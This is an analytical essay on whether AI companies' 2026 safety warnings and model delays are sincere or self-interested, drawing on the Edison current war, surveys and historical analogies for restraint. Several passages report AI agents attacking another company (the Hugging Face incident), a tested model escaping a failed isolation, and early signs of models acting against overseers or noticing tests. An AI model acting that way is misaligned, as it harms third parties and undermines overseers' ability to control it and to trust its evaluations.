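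The delays are also hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that only Anthropic knew the original November date and only Anthropic decides when it is satisfied. Its author still believes something was delayed, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. But Anthropic released new versions of its main products in September and on 9 November, so customers missed little.

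### Incidents, cost, competition and politics

Incidents explain OpenAI's delays better than warnings do. The company paused in August, three weeks before Coxon resigned, and named the Hugging Face attack as a reason. Its September pause also followed an incident. Warnings contributed less directly. OpenAI's rules, which grew out of the debates of 2023, set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability long before any model came near it. Without that threshold, the same test results might not have led to a pause.

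Anthropic's case is less clear. Amodei says no incident prompted the six-week delay, though he had named the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The stated purpose in the October filing was to protect the model from theft, which any company worth over a trillion dollars would want regardless of its views on extinction. Some of the delay might therefore have happened without any warnings.

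Lack of money can't be the cause, as Anthropic had just sold shares in a record-breaking debut. Delay does have a price, and Amodei called the postponed launches "costly", but its shares rose by about 8% that morning. (An index provider was adding the stock the same day, which probably explains part of the rise.)

The delays are short mostly because of competition. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls a month behind. Rodriguez argues that companies that pause will fall further behind in the future, because a rival whose AI does most of the research could gain several months in the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused while they were well ahead of nearly everyone else, and neither has shown what it would do if it were behind.

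Politics may matter more from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. In September, senators were already considering bills that would require developers to demonstrate their safety measures and submit models to government-backed testing, and would let courts block a release in the worst cases. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Companies and legislators have yet to settle whether a federal law would override state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely than before the election (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026), but any bill would still need the signature of a president who has called the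 danger a hoax.

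## Are AI companies' warnings sincere or self-interested?

President Trump thinks the talk of danger is designed to help China, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Most other people who distrust the warnings think they help the companies that issue them. Their complaints come down to three charges:

- Hype: a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which is what investors pay for.
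- Capture: alarm leads to rules that favour the large companies that helped to write them.
- Distraction: talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

Columnists often conflate hype, regulatory capture and distraction, which benefit companies under different conditions. Hype helps a company even if no government ever acts, but regulatory capture requires government action. Distraction works best if politicians hold hearings about the future and pass no laws.

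### What the critics say

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, whether or not its author intends that. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He argues that AI companies have to justify enormous spending, and that a technology able to end civilisation sounds worth the money. In his view, anyone who believes the technology is that powerful will also believe it can answer emails.

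After the Hugging Face incident, John Thickstun of Cornell University told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's account of it was mainly public relations, part of a campaign that began in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. He said OpenAI was openly warning of danger while implying that it deserved "large investments, and privileged regulatory status". The timing is consistent with his view. OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was holding GPT-2 back, set up a for-profit arm in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But the timing is also consistent with OpenAI being sincerely worried about spam and short of money.

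In September 2026, the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, suggested two ways that warnings could benefit AI companies. Asianet Newsable quotes him saying that "competition is coming up fast" and a slowdown would help the companies in the lead, and that stories of danger make useful "hype & puffery" before a share sale.

The theory behind the capture charge comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission. Some American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups never had to meet. Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and bootleggers, who had money at stake, kept following the issue after others lost interest. The theory is most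 useful for predicting which of several possible rules a government will adopt, because the bootleggers care about the details.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied this idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and his bootleggers are company heads who would profit if the government approved a few AI suppliers and shielded them from start-ups and free models. A $10 million annual audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for a company with $50 million. Andreessen had an interest too, because his firm invests in the kind of start-up that such rules would hurt.

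David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in September that Anthropic and OpenAI should stop building superintelligence if they think it is dangerous. He argued that demanding favourable rules in exchange for a slowdown could amount to "blackmail of the public and the political system". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, partly agrees. He says in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other's cooperation and could stop on their own.

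A newer version of the charge concerns the people who would test the models. The law Amodei asked for in November would let private organisations test new models if the government licensed them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, replies that these testers would come from a movement tied to Anthropic by money and friendship. The column does not prove everything it alleges. But few people know how to test these models, and many of them know each other, so a law could reasonably bar testers from taking money from the companies they examine.

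Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, thinks many of the safety views are "very genuinely held" but that commercial interest also plays a large part. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains that interest by citing a September estimate from Mozilla that cheaper models with downloadable weights trail the leading American ones by only about four months.

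Some people who have worked in the industry support the distraction charge. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while militaries were already using AI to kill. Atal Ahmadzai makes a separate complaint about responsibility in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), arguing that when a company says its model "went rogue", it presents its own engineering failure as the machine's misbehaviour. He is right that people at OpenAI designed the July test and the isolation that failed. But talk of danger gives a company little legal protection, since a maker that knew its product might do harm usually does worse in court than one with no reason to suspect it. Outside inspectors might protect companies better, and the investor Gavin Baker expects them to help limit AI companies' liability.

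### Edison against alternating current

Thomas Edison's campaign against alternating current shows what can happen when the person giving the warning plainly has a business to protect.

Edison's first New York power station, opened in 1882, supplied direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, and the power a wire wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. Edison therefore needed thick copper wires to limit the loss, and could serve customers only within about a mile. A transformer can raise or lower the voltage of alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. George Westinghouse, who entered the business in 1886, sent out alternating current at about 1,000 volts and lowered the voltage near each customer. A wire delivering the same power wastes only about an eightieth as much at 1,000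 volts as at 110. By the end of 1887 Westinghouse had built or contracted for 68 stations, compared with Edison's 121.

Edison seems to have privately believed that his rival's system was dangerous. He wrote to a colleague in 1886 that Westinghouse would "kill a customer within six months". In February 1888 his company published a pamphlet of warnings that listed deaths and also threatened competitors over patents.

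Electric wires really were killing people. Telegraph, telephone and lighting wires hung in tangles over New York, many of them badly insulated. In April 1888 a broken telegraph wire that had touched a high-voltage lighting line killed a boy, Moses Streiffer. That June an engineer, Harold Brown, wrote to the *New York Evening Post* to demand a limit of 300 volts on alternating current. Sending the same power through the same wire at 300 volts wastes about eleven times as much energy as at 1,000 volts. Brown's limit would have wrecked Westinghouse's business without affecting Edison's.

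Brown denied working for Edison, but Edison lent him a laboratory and an assistant. On 30 July 1888, before an audience at Columbia College, Brown gave a dog direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts. The dog survived, and he then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Critics objected that the earlier shocks had weakened it, and an animal-protection officer stopped him from using a second dog. Brown returned within days and killed more dogs, and in December he killed calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory.

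Brown also meant the December tests to persuade New York State, which had voted to replace hanging with electrocution, to use alternating current. He later won the job of supplying the equipment and secretly obtained Westinghouse generators so that the public would associate them with death. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed letters taken from Brown's office which showed that Edison's company had been supporting him. When the state executed William Kemmler a year later, the first shock failed to kill him.

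The worst publicity for overhead wires came from an accident in which Brown had no part. On 11 October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died in the wires above a busy Manhattan street, and a crowd saw his body hanging from them. The city began cutting down unsafe lines that winter. Edison wrote in the *North American Review* that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely, and he denied that burying the wires would make it safe. Westinghouse answered that electricity had killed five people in the city in 1888, while lighting gas had killed 23.

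Edison's company failed to persuade state legislatures to limit voltages. In 1892 it merged with a competitor that sold alternating-current equipment to form General Electric, and Edison lost control of the business. Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair in 1893, and by 1896 alternating current from Niagara Falls was reaching Buffalo.

Edison was right that high-voltage wires killed people. He was also partly right about the type of current, since at the frequencies utilities use, alternating current disturbs the heart more easily than direct current. His commercial interest shows most clearly in the remedy he asked for, a rule that would have removed his competitor. Better insulation and buried wires would have dealt with most of the danger, but he rejected burial. The warning failed because direct current was a poor substitute for anyone who lived more than a mile from a power station.

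Unlike Edison, who attacked a rival's product and praised his own, Amodei and Altman warn that their own products are dangerous too. That makes regulatory capture harder to achieve, but it fits well with the accusation that their warnings are hype.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all these accusations "clearly false". He argues that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders had the same fears before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

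His evidence about outsiders comes mainly from a survey by AI Impacts, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In December 2024 the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers. Asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

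The question covers disempowerment as well as death, so someone who expects machines to run the world and treat people kindly might count that outcome. The answers also look like rough impressions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the 2023 survey, 47% of those asked the general question gave a probability of at least 10%. Another group was asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, and 51% gave at least 10%, though this can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the narrower question should have produced lower answers. In the same survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

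The response rate is a more serious problem in principle. If every researcher who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, only about 5% of those invited would share the concern, instead of half. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains why this is unlikely. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. In 2023, when 15% replied, about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who said they had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. That result is the most reassuring, because these people had no cause to promote, but it tells us less about researchers who dislike the survey itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in an earlier round and regretted it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that such vague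 scenarios serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

Other surveys give lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked AI experts and forecasters with strong records for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. That question left out disempowerment, which may explain some of the difference. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. But anyone who cites the 1,580 should also mention that they split almost evenly on how fast AI should progress, with 34% preferring faster progress, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

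Alexander is therefore right that many outsiders are worried, and the companies cannot have invented the danger to sell shares. His claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff is harder to establish. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are under-represented in its sample, so nobody has comparable figures for them. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff, but it admits that it found them through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. Outsiders also disagree among themselves. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who objects that the predictions are too vague to test.

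The outsiders' alarm is also weaker evidence against the capture charge than Alexander supposes. Yandle's theory requires some advocates of regulation, the "Baptists", to be sincere. A company that wanted protective rules would find it much easier to get them if hundreds of independent professors were already alarmed.

### Company heads before they had companies

Alexander's evidence about Amodei is stronger. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about superintelligence and human survival that fills a 62-page transcript. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between companies and hoped they could cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei held this plan, recognisably the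 one he published in September 2026, years before he had a company to protect. Altman also called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's survival before he co-founded OpenAI.

This rules out the idea that either man made up his fear for a share sale. It does not show that the fear is well founded, because the people who run these companies are not a random sample. Suppose 10% of AI researchers are deeply afraid of the technology, and they are three times as likely as others to join a company that advertises its concern for safety. A quarter of its staff will then be deeply afraid, even though nobody there has learned anything that outsiders don't know. So a large number of worried employees at Anthropic is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Selection can also work the other way, because some of the most frightened people refuse to join or soon leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who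 puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told Palisade he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the risk.

Self-interest can also influence a sincere belief. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 and later comes to own part of an AI company may find it easy to conclude that the safest course is for his company to stay ahead.

### Would the plots work?

A company selling an AI assistant takes a risk by telling customers that AI might kill them. Kommersant's *Politico* reports a September poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted to suspend work on advanced AI, against 31% who wanted it to continue. Angry voters can bring in rules that companies don't want. Within days of OpenAI's July announcement, members of Congress proposed a compulsory "kill switch" that would let the government turn AI tools off.

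Yet the warnings did not visibly hurt Anthropic, which went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors seem not to have expected a real slowdown. In September the technology analyst Dan Ives said the debate was unlikely to change companies' plans to spend trillions of dollars on AI. This weakens the claim that the plots would be dumb, since a warning does a company little harm if the market expects it to change nothing. Nobody has shown that the warnings raised the share price either, and companies such as Nvidia have become enormously valuable without predicting catastrophe.

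Alexander's argument works best against the crudest form of the hype charge, that executives invent a danger for publicity. It works less well against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can dislike regulation in general and still gain from a particular rule. DuPont, for example, fought controls on CFCs until it expected rules that would bind its rivals and create a market for its substitutes.

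### Four kinds of evidence

Almost any warning can be both sincere and profitable, so the useful evidence of sincerity is what someone who did not believe the warning would be unlikely to say or do.

Early statements are strong evidence of sincerity, especially if they were made before the speaker could profit from them. Private statements also help when they match the public ones. Archives show insincerity in the case of Midgley, who praised alcohol fuel privately and later told chemists that only lead would work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, claimed the reverse about his former colleagues. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down in the press the fears they express in private. This is one person's account, but future lawsuits may make public the emails that could test it.

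Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the speaker's own interests. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi argues that AI companies are not running a scare campaign because, he says, they discourage their own staff from talking about extinction. That is reasonable, but a marketing department might also want only the chief executive to speak. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because the victim already knew about the breach.

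Giving up money is the hardest evidence of sincerity to fake. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. No head of a leading AI company has made a comparable sacrifice. Altman cited safety questions when he said OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, but a postponed sale may bring in just as much money later.

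The rules that a company requests are the best evidence about regulatory capture. A rule is suspicious if it would burden rivals more than the company requesting it and do little about the hazard, like Brown's voltage limit. Amodei's requests are mixed by this test. Embedded evaluators and a power to block training would first burden Anthropic and the few companies at its level, and the state laws passed so far apply only to large developers. By contrast, the tighter limits he wants on chip sales to China would put no burden on Anthropic. They may be justified on security grounds, but they would also slow the development of the cheaper models that threaten Anthropic's sales.

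### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines such evidence by multiplying the initial odds that a speaker believes his warning by how much more likely each new fact is if he believes it than if he does not. The numbers here are illustrative, for an imaginary company head, and start from even odds.

| Fact | Chance if he believes it | Chance if he does not | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| He voiced the same fear before he had a company | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
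| He repeats it shortly before a share sale | 60% | 90% | 3.3 to 1 |
| He keeps his job and his shares | 50% | 100% | 1.7 to 1 |
| He asks for limits that bind his own company | 60% | 30% | 3.3 to 1 |

Odds of 3.3 to 1 are a probability of about 77%. That figure depends mostly on the early statement. If a believer were only twice as likely as a non-believer to make it, instead of five times, the probability would be 57%. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the facts are independent once we know whether he believes the warning. This is doubtful, because a man about to sell shares must still hold them, so we may be counting the same reason for suspicion twice.

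Perhaps only 5% of researchers who believe the warnings would resign and give up millions in order to speak. But if 0.5% of those who don't believe them would, believers are ten times as likely to do so, and a resignation raises the probability that a researcher is sincere from 50% to 91%. Staying at the company is only mild evidence of insincerity, because few believers resign.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

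*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused the boom in AI investment, and that the boom made people worry more about extinction. This is a simpler explanation than the one some critics give, that talk of extinction caused the boom. Even if the talk did attract investment, it would not follow that it distracted anyone from present harms. OpenAI's agreements with departing staff restricted criticism of every kind, which is not what a company would do if it wanted them to talk about extinction.

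The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried participants much more.

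The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that one fear pushes out another in an individual's mind. They don't show what happens in a legislature, where committees have limited time, or in a foundation with a fixed budget. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is much less exposure than months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions, and cites other researchers who think warnings about the far future have made documented harms less visible to governments. Shoker's complaint is about distraction in institutions, so Hoes and Gilardi have not refuted her.

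The two kinds of harm also compete for attention less than the charge implies. Incident reports and outside testing would reveal a model that helps burglars as well as one that might escape. They would do little about military use or data centres' water use, and on those issues Shoker and other critics have the better case.

### When motive matters

Edison had a bad motive for warning about alternating current, but the hazard was real. Robert Kehoe, who defended leaded petrol for decades, may well have been sincere, but he was wrong. Whether Amodei is sincere is likewise a separate question from whether AI could kill everyone, and the technology would be no safer if he were lying.

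The same arithmetic shows how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. A sincere expert would warn 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it were not, since experts make mistakes. A warning from that expert should raise the listener's estimate to about 18%. A speaker who would give the warning in either case provides no information, so the estimate should stay at 10%. If the listener is 77% sure that the speaker is sincere, it should rise to about 15%. Doubts about the speaker's sincerity can therefore cancel the warning's effect, but they should not push the estimate below 10%.

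The motive behind a warning matters more when nobody else can check the facts. Anyone can repeat the measurements in a chemistry paper on ozone, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have seen what their unreleased models do. Motive also matters when companies make voluntary promises, because a company that slows down only to look responsible will speed up again when the delay becomes expensive. Independent evaluators with full access would reduce both problems, as long as somebody other than the companies chose and paid them.

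## When a historical case is a good guide to AI

Sceptics of the AI warnings cite railways and electricity, supporters of a slowdown cite the biologists of 1974, and pessimists cite the atomic bomb. Such comparisons sway people. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* reports a study in which historical analogies shifted support for a foreign policy by about 7%, but adds that people who draw such analogies have usually made up their minds already.

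### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. If one case, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known ways, and the source has a further feature, then the target may have it too. For example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

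Reid's list of likenesses proves little because he had no reason to think that moons or rotation produce life. The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out such arguments in a table with one column for each case. Each row shows a likeness between the cases, and each column shows the causal links within a case. She required that the likenesses be causally linked to the feature being inferred in the source, and that there be no known difference in anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, finds her rules slightly too strict. He proposes requiring a clear connection in the source between the likenesses and the feature being inferred, and no critical difference that would stop that connection from holding in the target.

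Counting similarities can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does now. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a more practical routine for officials in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), officials first list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers an analogy, they list the likenesses and the differences, and May advised more discussion if they had fewer than three of either. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him against one. They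 dropped less useful comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade.

Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. They called this "Alexander's question", after a doctor who put it to the panel advising on the 1976 swine flu vaccination. The lists help people notice what an advocate has left out, and Bartha's conditions help them decide which entries matter.

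### "People feared trains too"

The investor Sarah Guo told a *New York Times* conference that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The legal scholar Dickinson makes a more careful argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Dickinson sees people responding to new technologies, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, first with wonder, then with fear, and then with laws that protect established firms and suppress experiments. On this view, novelty causes fear whether or not there is any danger, so fear of AI is poor evidence of danger. This is the best version of the argument because novelty could also be causing the fear of AI.

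Railways are the usual example. Before them, nobody had travelled faster than a horse could gallop, and in the mid-nineteenth century trains frightened many people. Doctors speculated that the shaking could damage the brain, and newspapers reported on passengers who went mad in their carriages. The historian Amy Milne-Smith treats these stories as small media panics in *On the trail of madness*.

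Some of the patients were really ill, though. American Heritage calls "railway neurosis" perhaps the first recognised psychosomatic illness. Doctors blamed a related complaint, "railway spine", on physical damage to the spine. But when the American neurologist Francis Dercum examined the brains and spinal cords of two patients who had had severe symptoms for years, he found nothing wrong under the microscope, according to Hektoen International. The doctors had noticed a real problem but explained it badly. There seems to be no record of any of them predicting that trains would end civilisation, so Guo is comparing fears of very different sizes.

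Two later alarms are closer to the AI case. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied almost unanimously that it was safe. AI researchers have given no such reassurance, and half of those who answered the survey described earlier put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more.

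Programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would fail when 2000 began. Little went wrong, partly because they had spent years repairing the software, but countries that did much less also had few failures. The millennium bug may therefore have been a false alarm in some countries but not in others.

### Choosing a list of warnings

How often warnings turn out to be right depends heavily on the list. A list of famous panics contains almost no correct warnings, because people stop calling a warning a panic once it comes true. In Mazur's sample, 18 of 31 warnings (58%) were valid. The European Environment Agency's case studies lean toward correct warnings, since most are, as Hansen and Tickner note, warnings that nobody acted on.

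All three results could come from the same history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts have issued 200 warnings, of which 80 were right and 120 wrong. An author who collects panics finds a quarter of the wrong warnings and one in forty of the right ones. That makes 30 wrong and 2 right, so 6% of the list is right. An author who collects ignored warnings finds a quarter of the right ones and one in forty of the wrong ones. That makes 20 right and 3 wrong, so 87% of the list is right. The true share is 40%, though neither author has made a factual mistake.

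Mazur's list is the least slanted because its cases were chosen for public controversy rather than for their outcomes. A warning counted as valid if the threat to health was real, even if the worst forecast didn't come true, so the 58% figure is not the chance that AI will kill everyone. AI warnings have already met a similarly low standard, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company. There is no set of past cases from which to estimate a rate for human extinction.

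Mazur's clues for telling true warnings from false ones give a mixed result for AI. Many of the people who warn about AI are researchers at recognised institutions, which counts in their favour. But they often do so in open letters and blog posts rather than in ordinary research reports, and at a time when the news is full of other fears about AI. Resources adds that even the best-informed and most disinterested people can be misled at the frontier of research.

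No one can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. If many worlds each developed ten technologies, and each technology had a 5% chance of killing everyone, about 60% of the worlds would survive all ten. Their historians would report ten warnings and no extinctions, as would historians in a world where the technologies were harmless. Some philosophers would count survival as evidence of safety, since it is certain if the technologies are harmless and only 60% likely if they are dangerous. Even on that view, someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability of harmlessness only from 50% to about 63%.

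This is a reason to give little weight to humanity's survival so far, but the rest of history can still be informative, because smaller disasters and near misses leave observers. If technologies often came close to killing everyone, the historical record should contain many more near misses than disasters, and historians can check whether it does.

### "Restraint has happened before"

Katja Grace makes the best-known argument that people could slow AI. In 2022 she listed valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning, fracking, recreational drugs and several of the cases already discussed. She concludes that restraint is not radical, and she thinks people exaggerate economic pressure by treating any incentive as irresistible. Penicillin supports her view, since nobody hurried to develop it for eleven years despite its huge potential benefit.

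Grace also doubts that coordination requires a world government. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. She also argues that if a type of AI would probably destroy whoever built it, there is no more economic reason to build it than to build a useless machine.

The list shows that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, but not how likely they are to give up AI. Human cloning disgusts much of the public, and a government that wanted cleverer citizens would have to wait about twenty years for the results, whereas an AI company can sell this year's model while it trains the next. Grace's point about self-destruction is sound, but it applies only if the builders agree that their machine would destroy them, and the companies that train frontier models think they can avoid that. She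 concedes that people may be wrong about the danger.

Matthijs Maas identifies what earlier cases of restraint had in common. In his Verfassungsblog essay he lists three conditions that seem to have helped:

- Developers faced a long road to an uncertain payoff, with nothing profitable to sell along the way.
- A single institution controlled the technology.
- The public disliked it.

Maas wrote in 2022 that all three were absent or weaker for AI. That is still true of the first, and no single institution controls the field, but public dislike has grown. In the September 2026 poll mentioned earlier, 48% of Americans wanted to suspend work on advanced AI. But dislike alone has not been enough in the past. Buyers of leaded petrol had little say over what refiners put in it. People who dislike AI may still use it at work.

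Maas's list includes AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. Maas also suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's models, may have arrived decades late because early funding and attention went to a rival approach. If so, funding decisions have already delayed AI for longer than any warning has.

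### "The bomb was built anyway"

Pessimists argue that governments built the hydrogen bomb, the most dangerous weapon in history, despite scientists' warnings, and that they will do the same with AI. The argument has some force. Acheson backed the bomb because he did not trust the Soviet Union to hold back, and American officials now say much the same about China.

Scientists failed to stop the development of the atomic bomb, but governments later ended most nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and most states that considered nuclear weapons gave them up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) therefore draws the opposite lesson, treating nuclear arms control as the fullest record of hostile superpowers building limits that each could verify. It also defends the comparison because AI researchers already know the basic ideas of nuclear deterrence. That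 familiarity makes the comparison easier to follow, but it isn't evidence that the two cases work alike.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI to nuclear weapons, repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe that the bomb is a single case. The political scientist Alexander George called lessons from one case dangerous in foreign policy generally. The review cites the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control as a reason to avoid plans that would lock in one side's lead. But it also treats the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and the physicist Niels Bohr's proposal of international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, as precedents for ambitious proposals. The point about lock-in applies directly to Amodei's plan, which asks China to cooperate while the United States tightens its limits on chip sales.

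Narayanan and Kapoor draw a stronger reason for pessimism from the successes of nuclear control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, the main techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise identifies how fast AI spreads as the key difference, because people can copy a released model cheaply.

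The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, whereas estimates put the lead of the best American AI models at about four to twelve months. Advanced chips are a partial bottleneck because training a leading model takes many of them, but if others can train an equivalent model more cheaply a few months later, the bottleneck only delays them. Narayanan and Kapoor support using that delay to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. They fear that governments trying to stop the spread of such models altogether would have to restrict more and more of what people may publish.

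Their example of failed control is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. The case is a good guide to controlling AI models that companies have already released, because those models are also files that people can copy. It is a poorer guide to controlling the training of new models, which takes a billion-dollar data centre that can't be copied like a file.

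The belief that nobody can stop a technology also has real consequences when influential people hold it, even if it is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with this remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is a clear example. *Are Technologies Inevitable?* finds evidence for and against inevitability, since people have explored only a small and haphazard part of what they could build, but may reach the most useful inventions by many routes. Fission looks like one of those inventions, because teams in Paris and New York found the extra neutrons within weeks of each other.

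### Seven features that decide whether a lesson transfers

| Feature | What it did in a past case | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at every step | Helped leaded petrol spread; its absence made geoengineering easy to leave alone | Strong, since companies sell each new model |
| Rivalry between states | Defeated the advice against the hydrogen bomb | Strong, though the US and China are talking |
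| Number of suppliers | A few CFC makers could move the whole market | A few at the frontier, many more some months behind |
| Ease of monitoring | Made a ban on tests in the air possible | Outsiders can see large data centres, but not what happens inside |
| Substitutes | Let spray-can makers give up CFCs at little cost | Older models do many jobs, but don't replace being ahead |
| Makers who warn | Produced the 1974 pause; failed in 1949, when the government found other scientists | Yes, including the heads of leading companies |
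| Technology that may act against its overseers | No close precedent | Early signs, mostly in tests |

Most of these features make it easier to use AI than to hold it back. The two features governments could most easily change are suppliers and monitoring, because a law could require the few leading companies to admit inspectors. Having few suppliers helped restrict CFCs only once a treaty with trade penalties stopped others from taking over the market, and no such treaty exists for AI.

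The last feature is the hardest to judge from history. The closest parallel in the six cases is weeds that evolved resistance to glyphosate, but they did not undermine this control intentionally, and no chemical or crop has been able to tell that it was being tested.

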